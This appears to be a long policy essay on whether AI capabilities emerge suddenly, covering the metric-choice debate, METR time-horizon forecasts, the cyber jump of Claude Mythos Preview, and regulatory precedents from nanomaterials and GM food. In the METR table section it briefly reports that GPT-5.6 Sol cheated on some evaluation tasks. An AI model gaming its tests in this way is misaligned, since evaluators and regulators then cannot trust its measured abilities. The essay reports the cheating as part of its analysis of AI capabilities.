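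Small tests make gains look more sudden than they are. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so the graph shows no ability when the model has a little. Schaeffer and colleagues list this as another cause of apparent emergence, along with having too few large models to fill in the curve. They assume that errors on different tokens are independent, which they concede is not really true, but they defend the assumption because it reproduces the published curves.

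Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in a different way, because the model gets the mark only if it gives the right option more probability than any other. With two options, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 on the right one turns a fail into a pass. The Brier score, which for such questions is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right answer, moves only from 0.26 to 0.24. Zhao describes the general case as a hidden score that rises smoothly as a·log(s) + b with scale s, which a pass mark turns into a step from 0 to 1. A test with hundreds of questions will still rise gradually if models pass different questions at different sizes. The whole test jumps only if many questions cross the pass mark together, and the pass mark does not explain why they would.

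### Testing the explanation on GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues could test this directly on GPT-3, because OpenAI sold access to four sizes of it, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for exactly correct answers of four or five digits, scores stayed near zero and then jumped at the largest model. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct each answer, and by that measure the models improved steadily with size.

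They also wrote many more test questions. Models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic got a few answers exactly right, more than chance would give, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer. p^L predicts both results, so the explanation works well for these two tasks. But the smooth line and the jump both pass through only four points, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

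The general scaling law also doesn't imply smooth improvement in arithmetic, which has to be shown with arithmetic results. With Liu and Gore's exponent of one sixth, doubling the compute removes about 11 per cent of the error above the floor on ordinary text. If the loss on a ten-token answer fell by that much, a 35 per cent exact-match score would rise only to about 39. GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic rose above chance within one doubling, so its accuracy on digits must have improved far faster than its prediction of text in general. This is quite possible, since sums make up a tiny part of the text and barely affect the average. A smooth fall in average loss therefore doesn't guarantee smooth progress on a particular task, and later work such as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports jumps even on continuous scores.

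### The survey of scores and the jumps made on purpose

Most of the other model families were closed to outsiders, so for them Schaeffer and colleagues used the published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any sensible scoring method. They used BIG-bench's emergence score, which divides the total rise in performance by the typical step from one model to the next. A task with scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 per cent at five model sizes gets 60/15, or 4. One with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 64 per cent gets 63/1, or 63.

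At most five of the 39 scoring methods examined showed any sign of emergence. The emergent abilities on a list that Wei annotated by hand appeared under only four methods, and two of those, multiple-choice marking and exact match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

The 92 per cent figure is less decisive than it sounds. Multiple choice and exact match are the natural ways to mark a question with a right answer, so the figure's significance depends on how many tasks used them in the first place. If nearly all did, we would expect about 92 per cent even if the scoring had nothing to do with the jumps. The direct comparison is better evidence. The scores of Google's LaMDA had jumped on several tasks under multiple-choice marking, and the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored its answers to the same tasks with the Brier score.

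Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In their 2022 survey, they measured the loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved in the smaller LaMDA models even while the usual scores stayed at chance. But they found nothing in the loss curves that predicted where the scores would jump. They also rescored three tasks with methods that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference answer. The jumps remained, and they concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

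Schaeffer and colleagues responded to that second test with simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE scores fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.1. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, so a correct three-word answer can score zero. A measure that gives partial credit in principle may therefore give very little in practice. This weakens the 2022 test, but it doesn't show that those three tasks improved smoothly.

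Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced jumps to show that scoring alone can create them. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities there. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, the same networks appeared to gain the ability abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only if every image in a group was classified correctly.

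The image experiments show that a sudden rise on a graph is not by itself evidence that the model changed suddenly. They can't show that scoring produced every jump in the language models, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. Their wording also softened between versions. The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the published paper called it "possibly responsible for some" and allowed that others may really appear abruptly.

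Both sides also had to rely on someone's judgement of what counts as a jump. The published paper uses a BIG-bench task on the periodic table as its example of a reported emergent ability, but Wei lists that task as improving smoothly. With about 220 tasks, 40 scoring methods and 10 model families, there are close to 90,000 curves (the paper's figure of about a million is too high), enough that a few will jump by chance.

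### When every step has to work

Wei's main reply was that exact match is often the right way to score answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the person who asked. Anderljung and colleagues' self-driving car example makes the same point for regulators.

Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As the athlete trains, the height of the jump grows smoothly, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero and then rises quickly. Barak argues that many real tasks are like rows of hurdles. A long piece of reasoning needs every step to be right, because one bad step can throw off the rest.

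If any error ruins a 100-step job, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, which would look excellent on most tests, finishes fewer than one job in a hundred. At 99 per cent per step it finishes about 37 per cent of jobs (0.99^100), and at 99.9 per cent it finishes about 90 per cent. A test of single steps would show the improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent as a gain of less than one percentage point, which noise could easily hide. Yet the model at 99 per cent needs someone to check its work, while the one at 99.9 per cent can perhaps run alone.

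So the scoring argument is right about the arithmetic but doesn't resolve the practical concern. If a safety rule is supposed to prevent a completed attack on a computer network, the regulator needs to count completed attacks, and these can go from rare to routine while every underlying skill improves gradually. This matters for the second step of the continuity argument, which claims that scaling changes only how well a model does things. Schaeffer and colleagues give that step its best support, but gradual improvement in the underlying skills can turn a product that can't do a job into one that can.

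Treating a task as 100 independent steps is crude, and real tasks can be easier or harder than that implies. If an agent catches and fixes half its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent, and the share of jobs it completes rises from 37 to 61 per cent. A model's results could therefore improve sharply if it learned to check its work, even if it got no better at the individual steps.

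Partial credit is the better measure of risk when a person works with the model. A novice trying to make something dangerous can find an explanation of a failed step elsewhere or ask the model again, so a model that gets 60 of 100 steps right may already be a great help.

Repeated attempts matter most when failed attempts have no consequences. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of system once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who runs 100 trials will usually see no successes and may report that the ability is absent. An attacker who can run 5,000 trials, and can tell when one has worked, has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that small models' scores were low but above chance is reassuring about sudden jumps, but it is worrying for this sort of misuse because it means the ability was there before the standard test could detect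 it.

### Sharp is one thing, unpredictable another

Schaeffer and colleagues divide the claim of emergence into two properties. Sharpness means that an ability goes from absent to present over a narrow range of scale. Unpredictability means that nobody can predict the scale at which this will happen. Either property can occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. Water freezes sharply at a known temperature, for example, while the price of a house over ten years can change gradually and still be hard to forecast.

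The critics make the stronger case that many of the reported abilities did not appear sharply, but they have shown less about whether such abilities can be predicted. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for", and Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if artificial general intelligence emerges "we should be able to see it coming". Their experiments don't support claims that strong. They rescored existing models and found a smooth line through the results, which is easier than forecasting a large model's score from small models alone. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict when a given measure will show an abrupt improvement, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

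Wei argued that a smooth substitute score is valuable if it lets someone predict the strict one, but when he wrote he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He noted that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from a model with half its compute.

The formula p^L suggests that an evaluator could measure the reliability of single steps in small models, extrapolate it to larger ones, and raise it to the power of the number of steps. But small errors in the forecast compound over many steps. In the 100-step job, if the forecast of 99 per cent per step could be off by half a percentage point either way, the share of completed jobs could be anywhere from 22 to 61 per cent. The evaluator also has to know what the steps are. Barak points out that people often can't break a task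 into its parts before anyone has solved it, so even a perfect forecast of the loss might not reveal which tasks a model with ten times the compute will be able to do.

For regulation, the unpredictability of a new ability matters more than its suddenness. If officials knew that an ability would arrive at a certain scale, they could write the rule in advance, even if the ability came abruptly. Liability law and sector rules are less affected by either property, since they apply to whatever the product turns out to do. Unpredictability causes the most trouble for decisions made before a training run starts, such as whether to license it, because there is no finished model to test and officials must rely on forecasts.

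How much warning a regulator gets still depends on how sharply ability rises from one release to the next. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and even if ability rises smoothly with size, a model can go from useless to useful in one such step. A regulator would get more warning by measuring something that starts to improve earlier, in smaller models. In the ten-token example, an agency that had recorded single-token accuracy would have seen 50 per cent and could start to extrapolate. An agency that had recorded exact matches would have seen 0.1 per cent, or more probably zero, and would have stopped tracking the task.

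## Which jumps are real, and can they be forecast?

Changing the scoring method removes many of the 2022 jumps, but not all. Researchers have since found abilities that stay flat and then rise even on scores that give partial credit, mostly in models small enough to train many times. Developers usually train a frontier model only once, so the evidence for frontier models consists of test scores over time. In that evidence, a real jump is a score well above the earlier trend.

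### A turning point in prediction error

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all with the same network design and mix of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pre-training loss instead of size. On each of 12 tests, models with the same loss got about the same score, regardless of their number of parameters or amount of training text.

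On eight of the tests, such as reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at guessing level until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), a Chinese equivalent, a set of school maths problems and its Chinese translation.

Du and colleagues then checked whether pass-or-fail marking explained the flat stretch. On the two exam sets, the probability that each model gave to the right option showed the same turning point. The Brier score, which here adds up the squared errors on all the options, is harder to interpret because it also improved before the turning point. They argue that such an improvement need not mean progress on the task, and a simple calculation supports this. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 1.5 on average,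 and one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Lower is better, so a model can halve its Brier score by becoming less sure of its guesses, without learning any answers.

The evidence for the turning point comes from only three long training runs that crossed the threshold. The 28 smaller runs, on at most 500 billion tokens each, all stayed near guessing on the four tests. The four tests are also only two kinds of test in two languages. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty rather than format separates them from the other eight, since scores rose smoothly on a reading test with the same multiple-choice format as MMLU. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, describes another proposed explanation, in which parts of a network that memorise examples compete with parts that learn general rules.

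Scaling laws predict loss from compute, so a developer who knows the loss at which an ability appeared could work out when it should reappear in the next model built the same way. Other developers can't apply the figure of 2.2 to their own models, because it belongs to one mix of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Du and colleagues also found the threshold only after models had crossed it, so such thresholds can't be used to forecast an ability that no model has yet shown.

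### Training the same model 200 times

Training starts from random numbers and processes the text in random order, so two runs with identical settings produce different models. Scaling studies usually train only one model at each size, so they can't show how much this randomness matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

In one study, researchers trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 runs at each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that could handle the longer sums and another that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of runs that got more than 20 per cent of the longer sums right rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. On a similar counting task, the researchers could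 pick one random seed that gave a smooth curve across sizes and another that gave a sudden jump, even though the data and settings were the same.

Suppose a developer trains one model at each of four sizes, and the chances of learning some ability are 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent. If the runs are independent, the ability first appears at the second size 27 per cent of the time, at the third 38 per cent and at the fourth 23 per cent. The chance of success rises steadily with size, but the developer still can't predict which model will have the ability first.

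Zhao and colleagues also tested whether strict marking had created the two groups. They scored each sum by the largest loss on any one of its digits, a measure with no pass mark, and the groups remained. One change was abrupt on any measure. Models with a single layer never learned the longer sums, however wide the layer, but a group of successful runs appeared when the models reached three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum size at which models can learn the skill. Most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger.

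Repeating full training runs on real language models would have cost too much, so one study used two small published models from the Qwen2.5 family. It reset their final layers to random values and continued training on a mix of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 restarts for each mix. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most restarts of the smaller, 500-million-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, they split into a group near zero and a group scoring 25 per cent or above. When the share was above 20 per cent, all 80 restarts scored about 25 per cent or higher. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that score with the 10 per cent mix.

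A model that guesses scores 25 per cent on a four-option test. The main difference between the groups was therefore whether a run had learned to answer in the right format, a real but modest change. Learning the format can't explain the turning point Du and colleagues found, because their models were already scoring 25 per cent when it occurred.

The two studies' findings on loss also differ somewhat. Du and colleagues found that equal loss meant equal scores. In the Qwen experiment, loss on ordinary text formed a single smooth cluster across the restarts, while loss on MMLU questions split into two, so the successful runs could not have been identified from ordinary loss alone. The most likely explanation is that loss predicts scores well for abilities comfortably within a model's reach and poorly for abilities at the edge of it, where success depends on chance.

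### How far small models are a guide

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a sudden change in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters. It learned to write one character at a time from about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They ran it five times and sampled its output throughout training. For a long while it produced fragments, and its correctly formed words averaged about 1.5 characters. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), the average rose quickly towards 2.5.

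The main measure was the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. The count was the number of correct words in each stretch of 21 words. The index is about 1 if correct words turn up at random and lower if they turn up regularly. It fell below 1 at about the same point in training, although the ordinary loss curves showed nothing unusual.

They present this as a real reorganisation because several measures changed together. But all the measures start by sorting words into correct and incorrect, and a word counts as correct only if every character is right. This is exact match again, so the study doesn't escape the earlier criticism as fully as they suggest. The timing also varies between measures. The number of different correct words, for example, grew fastest from about epoch 250 to 400. They also varied how long one model trained, so their results don't directly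 show what happens when a developer builds a larger one.

All of these experiments are far smaller than frontier training runs. The Hong and Hong model had about 1/150,000 as many parameters as the largest PaLM. The biggest run by Du and colleagues took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, roughly 1/200 of 10^26. All three studies also leave out reinforcement learning, which has supplied much of the recent gain. They show that a network can acquire a skill abruptly while its loss falls smoothly, and there is no obvious reason why size would prevent this. But the specific thresholds don't transfer to larger models. The role of chance is the finding most likely to transfer, but nobody can measure it at the frontier because no developer will train the same giant model 80 times.

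### Asking for more than a jump

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to how the whole debate uses the word "emergence". In complexity science, a property is emergent when a system can be described in a new and much simpler way that still predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict water's flow from its mass, length and pressure without tracking each molecule. The change need not be sudden. The paper lists five signs of emergence, several of which should be present: new internal organisation that comes with size, a rapid change of phase, compression of information inside the system, new building blocks for representing that information, and the ability to apply what was learned to different tasks.

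A higher test score establishes none of these by itself. A computer program's performance may jump when someone adds the last component it needs to work, but nobody would call that emergence. Language models pose a similar problem because training adjusts every parameter towards the desired output. To show emergence, researchers would have to look inside the network and find a simpler structure that produces the new ability. Krakauer and colleagues accept some results as candidates, including a study in which test loss dropped as a new internal representation of grammar appeared. They consider the evidence incomplete in every case, partly because outsiders rarely know what was in the training text and can't rule out memorised answers.

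This standard is reasonable for science, and it is a good reason not to use "emergent" as a synonym for "dangerous", but it would make a poor test for safety rules. A model that had memorised ten thousand separate tricks for breaking into servers could do serious harm, even though it might have no simple internal structure. A developer could cite Krakauer and colleagues to argue that a sudden gain was only a difference in degree, which under the continuity argument needs no new law, even though the harm would be the same.

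They also admit in their paper that no existing theory can predict which tasks a model will manage simply by getting larger and which need a change in how it works inside. Forecasters therefore mostly extrapolate from past results.

### Forecasting from earlier models

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, maintains the best-known trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then fits a curve for each model:

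P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which P is 50 per cent), and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

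From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) then expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 on the old set. The choice of tasks alone made progress look about a quarter faster. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested the effect of uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons.

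The trend was also fairly smooth through a period when a jump seemed plausible. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen good arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by then, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning and finishing training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress did speed up, with a doubling time of around 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024, but he saw no very large jumps.

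Measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people can itself create jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest gain in ability, while moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain.

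One published forecast was too low even though it allowed for some acceleration over the long-run trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The best model measured at that point had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

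By then the measurement was becoming unreliable, since a test can measure a model's ability only if it includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. METR staff warned that the Opus 4.6 figure was extremely noisy, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the later figures and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

| Model | METR published | 50 per cent horizon | Interval |
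|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | no reliable estimate |

GPT-5.6 Sol has three figures because it cheated on some tasks. The lowest counts those attempts as failures, the middle one excludes them, and the highest counts them as successes.

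METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but models lagged on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the results useful.

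Benchmark horizons also overstate what models do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of their internal AI use. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap matters less for a regulator worried about misuse, because breaking into a computer is closer to a checkable task than to ordinary office work.

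### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to selected organisations, which used the model to secure their own software under Project Glasswing. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. The review is one of the most careful measurements of a possible jump in frontier AI capabilities.

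An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Someone extending the line early in the year would have expected the April level of exploit writing in about November.

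The choice of scoring method doesn't explain this gain either. Much of the gain was measured on four benchmarks that don't all score the same way. ExploitGym gives credit only for a full takeover using a known flaw. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for partial progress, and the simulated networks of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) count how many steps of an attack the model completes. Scores rose sharply on all of them with Mythos Preview.

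The jump was easy to miss at first. Scores on several older benchmarks were already near the maximum, so those tests could not separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, and some evaluators had tested an early version that was in fact close to GPT-5.5. The difference became clear once researchers built harder tests and ran the April version. This is the reverse of the problem Schaeffer and colleagues described, in which tests that are too hard hide early progress.

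It is less clear that there was a jump in finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so the organisations were also searching far harder. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious.

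A gain in only one of the two skills can still matter a great deal. If earlier models could often find a flaw but rarely exploit it, better exploit writing would raise the number of completed attacks much more than the gain in average cyber skill would suggest. On CyScenarioBench, which counts only complete attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with 16.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

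Other evidence makes it less clear whether this was one jump or a faster trend. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identifies a notable jump two months earlier, with Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and in February revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the revised trend. At a 4.7-month doubling time, seven months of progress would multiply the length of tasks a model can handle by about 2.8, though Epoch AI's index doesn't measure task length directly.

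### Does compute set the timing?

Mythos is the best candidate for a frontier jump that came from scale. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the trend after accounting for its larger size, and that the break in trend was developers' renewed ability to build bigger models. This is consistent with the outside guess that Mythos was among the first models to make good use of 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. If both are right, someone who knew the size of the run could have expected an unusually strong model, but would have had much less reason to expect the largest gain to be in writing exploits.

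The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview is harder to explain by size. Both are checkpoints of the same model, saved at different points in its development, so they presumably have the same number of parameters. Yet the early version was about level with GPT-5.5 in cyber skill, and the April version was far ahead. Epoch AI doesn't explain what changed between them. A regulator who knew only the model's scale would have had no reason to treat the two versions differently.

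Loss has also become a less reliable guide to capability. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, another way of expressing prediction error, recently broke from their earlier trend, but two broad indices of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Even if this is wrong, the mismatch makes it harder to infer ability from loss the way Du and colleagues could with their small models.

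Progress may also be speeding up for reasons other than compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing research on AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). dprkay, a commenter on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope also fits the data well. On that reading, progress after Mythos has been 1.63 times as fast as before it, a smaller speed-up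 than METR estimates.

How often real jumps occur depends on what counts as a jump. Du and colleagues found a threshold in 4 of 12 tests, but these were ordinary exams and maths problems on small models. At the frontier, METR's time horizons grew without a very large jump from 2019 to 2025, and the clearest exception since then is exploit writing in 2026. Large departures from trend look uncommon, perhaps one in several years for any one broad ability, though few abilities have been tested well enough for long enough to estimate a reliable rate.

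More compute makes a new ability more likely, but the amount of compute hasn't predicted when a particular ability would arrive. Extrapolating the trend in the ability itself has been more accurate, though for exploit writing the forecast was still off by about seven months. This method works only while the tests include tasks that the newest models can't yet do.

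## How has law treated other products that changed only in size or degree?

Regulators in other fields have often had to decide whether an altered product counts as new, usually before anyone knew what the alteration would do. Some look at what the product is made of or used for, and others at how it was made or how big it is.

The decision matters because many agencies have more power over new products than over familiar ones. A US company must generally notify the government at least 90 days before making a new industrial chemical, and officials can then restrict it. Companies can usually start making an existing chemical without this notice.

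### Smaller grains of the same chemical

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps an inventory of chemicals already in commerce and treats any chemical missing from it as new. Nanomaterials, which have structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across, are hard to classify under this system because many are existing chemicals in very fine particles, which behave differently from coarser ones. Reactions happen at a particle's surface, and a gram of spheres with density ρ and diameter d has a surface area of 6/(ρd). Cutting the diameter from 10 micrometres to 10 nanometres therefore gives each gram a thousand times as much surface without changing the molecules.

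EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explained how the agency would classify these materials. The statute defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", which EPA took to mean the kinds and number of atoms, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Under this test, diamond and graphite are different chemicals, though both are pure carbon. But a nanoscale powder of a chemical on the inventory is an existing chemical, even if its small particles give it different properties. EPA conceded that a chemical's form might matter in judging its risk. It also wrote that it was not setting a precedent for its other programmes or for other agencies.

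EPA reviewed some nanomaterials before manufacture and not others, for reasons that had little to do with hazard. Carbon nanotubes have no larger counterpart with the same structure, and EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Inventory Status of Carbon Nanotubes* (2008) told manufacturers that many nanotubes might be new chemicals. According to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, the agency has reviewed more than 160 new-chemical notices for nanoscale materials since 2005, and has limited their uses, required protective equipment and ordered tests. A company that made nanoscale particles of a chemical already on the inventory did not have to file such a notice.

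EPA filled part of this gap nine years later, using a separate power to collect information. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires companies to report once on each nanoscale form they make, including how much they produce, who is exposed and any health data they already have, but it doesn't require new tests. The rule covers a material only if its size gives it a property that larger particles lack and that property is a reason for making it at that size.

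The agency also had to decide how large a difference makes a separate form. Under its main test, the company must have changed its process to alter the material, and both the average particle size and at least one property that matters for safety must have shifted by more than seven standard deviations. For example, if one form has a surface area of 50 square metres per gram with a standard deviation of 5, another form's surface area must exceed 85. EPA chose this combination so that ordinary variation between batches would not trigger a report.

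The European Union went further by adding specific requirements for nanomaterials to REACH, its chemicals law, which already required companies to register substances with safety data. The Commission had concluded that REACH was the best framework available but needed these additions. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) defines a nanoform as a form of a substance in which at least half the particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Companies must supply separate information for each nanoform, or for a group of similar ones if they can justify the grouping. Similar molecular structure alone does not justify a grouping. EPA's 2008 test treated molecular structure as decisive, though for a different purpose.

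The Commission changed some of the tests as well as the paperwork. A standard test for genetic damage exposes bacteria to the chemical, but some nanoforms can't get through a bacterium's cell wall, so a harmful one could pass. When the bacterial test is unsuitable, companies must use other methods, such as tests on mammalian cells. The precedent carried over only because someone checked whether the old test still worked for nanoforms.

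Compliance was slow. Within two months of the rules taking effect in January 2020, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) had nanoform data for only 36 substances, against about 300 it had expected, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Urges Companies to Provide More Data on Nanoforms* (2020). The total rose to 81 by March 2021 and 130 that September. Some companies still didn't know that the rules applied to them. Any rule based on degree has this practical weakness, because producers first have to notice that they have crossed the threshold.

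### New methods and familiar foods

Genetically modified food raised the opposite problem from AI scaling, which keeps the method but may change the product. Genetic engineering was a new method, but the food often looked much the same. The United States decided to regulate the product, while the European Union regulated the process.

In 1984 the White House set up a working group to consider whether laws written for the products of traditional breeding were adequate for genetically engineered ones. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) reports that the group found them adequate "for the most part". Existing laws could protect the public sooner than new ones, and no single statute seemed able to cover everything from drugs to pesticides. So a product's use would still determine which agency reviewed it. David Kingsbury,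 who led the scientific group behind the guidelines, said that officials would judge a product "not by the technique by which it is developed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Separate Agencies Remain but Review Period Speeded Up*. Senator Albert Gore complained that the framework left a bureaucratic muddle and exempted some engineered products from special review.

The framework did not fully follow Kingsbury's principle. EPA would treat a microbe that combined genetic material from different genera as a new chemical, subject to the same advance notice as a new solvent. A microbe engineered within one genus needed only an informational report if none of its genetic material came from a disease-causing organism. Officials still considered how far a developer had departed from nature when regulating the organisms that worried them most, those that could multiply outdoors.

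The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 1992 *Statement of Policy* describes breeding techniques as a continuum and bases a food's legal status on its "objective characteristics" and intended use. FDA relies mainly on its power to act against unsafe food already on sale, and requires prior approval only when breeders add a substance that differs enough from ordinary food components to raise safety questions. Companies need not submit a new variety for review before selling it, as Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains, but the 1992 policy invites them to consult FDA informally first.

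This policy relied on the claim that engineered food resembles ordinary food, but also on how breeders already tested new varieties. FDA pointed out that they ran field trials of 10 to 20 site-years (sites multiplied by years) for some plants and 75 to 100 for others, and discarded plants with unwanted traits. FDA also knew which plants to check for toxicants, because in the few cases where a commercial variety had reached unsafe levels of one, a parent species was already known for it. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops had been less safe than conventional ones, so applying the existing approach to engineered crops seems to have worked for food safety.

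In Europe, whether a plant with altered DNA needed authorisation depended on the technique used to alter it. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law on genetically modified organisms covered plants made by newer gene-editing methods, while older methods that cause random mutations with radiation or chemicals remained exempt because they had a long safety record. Two plants with the same change in their DNA could therefore face different rules.

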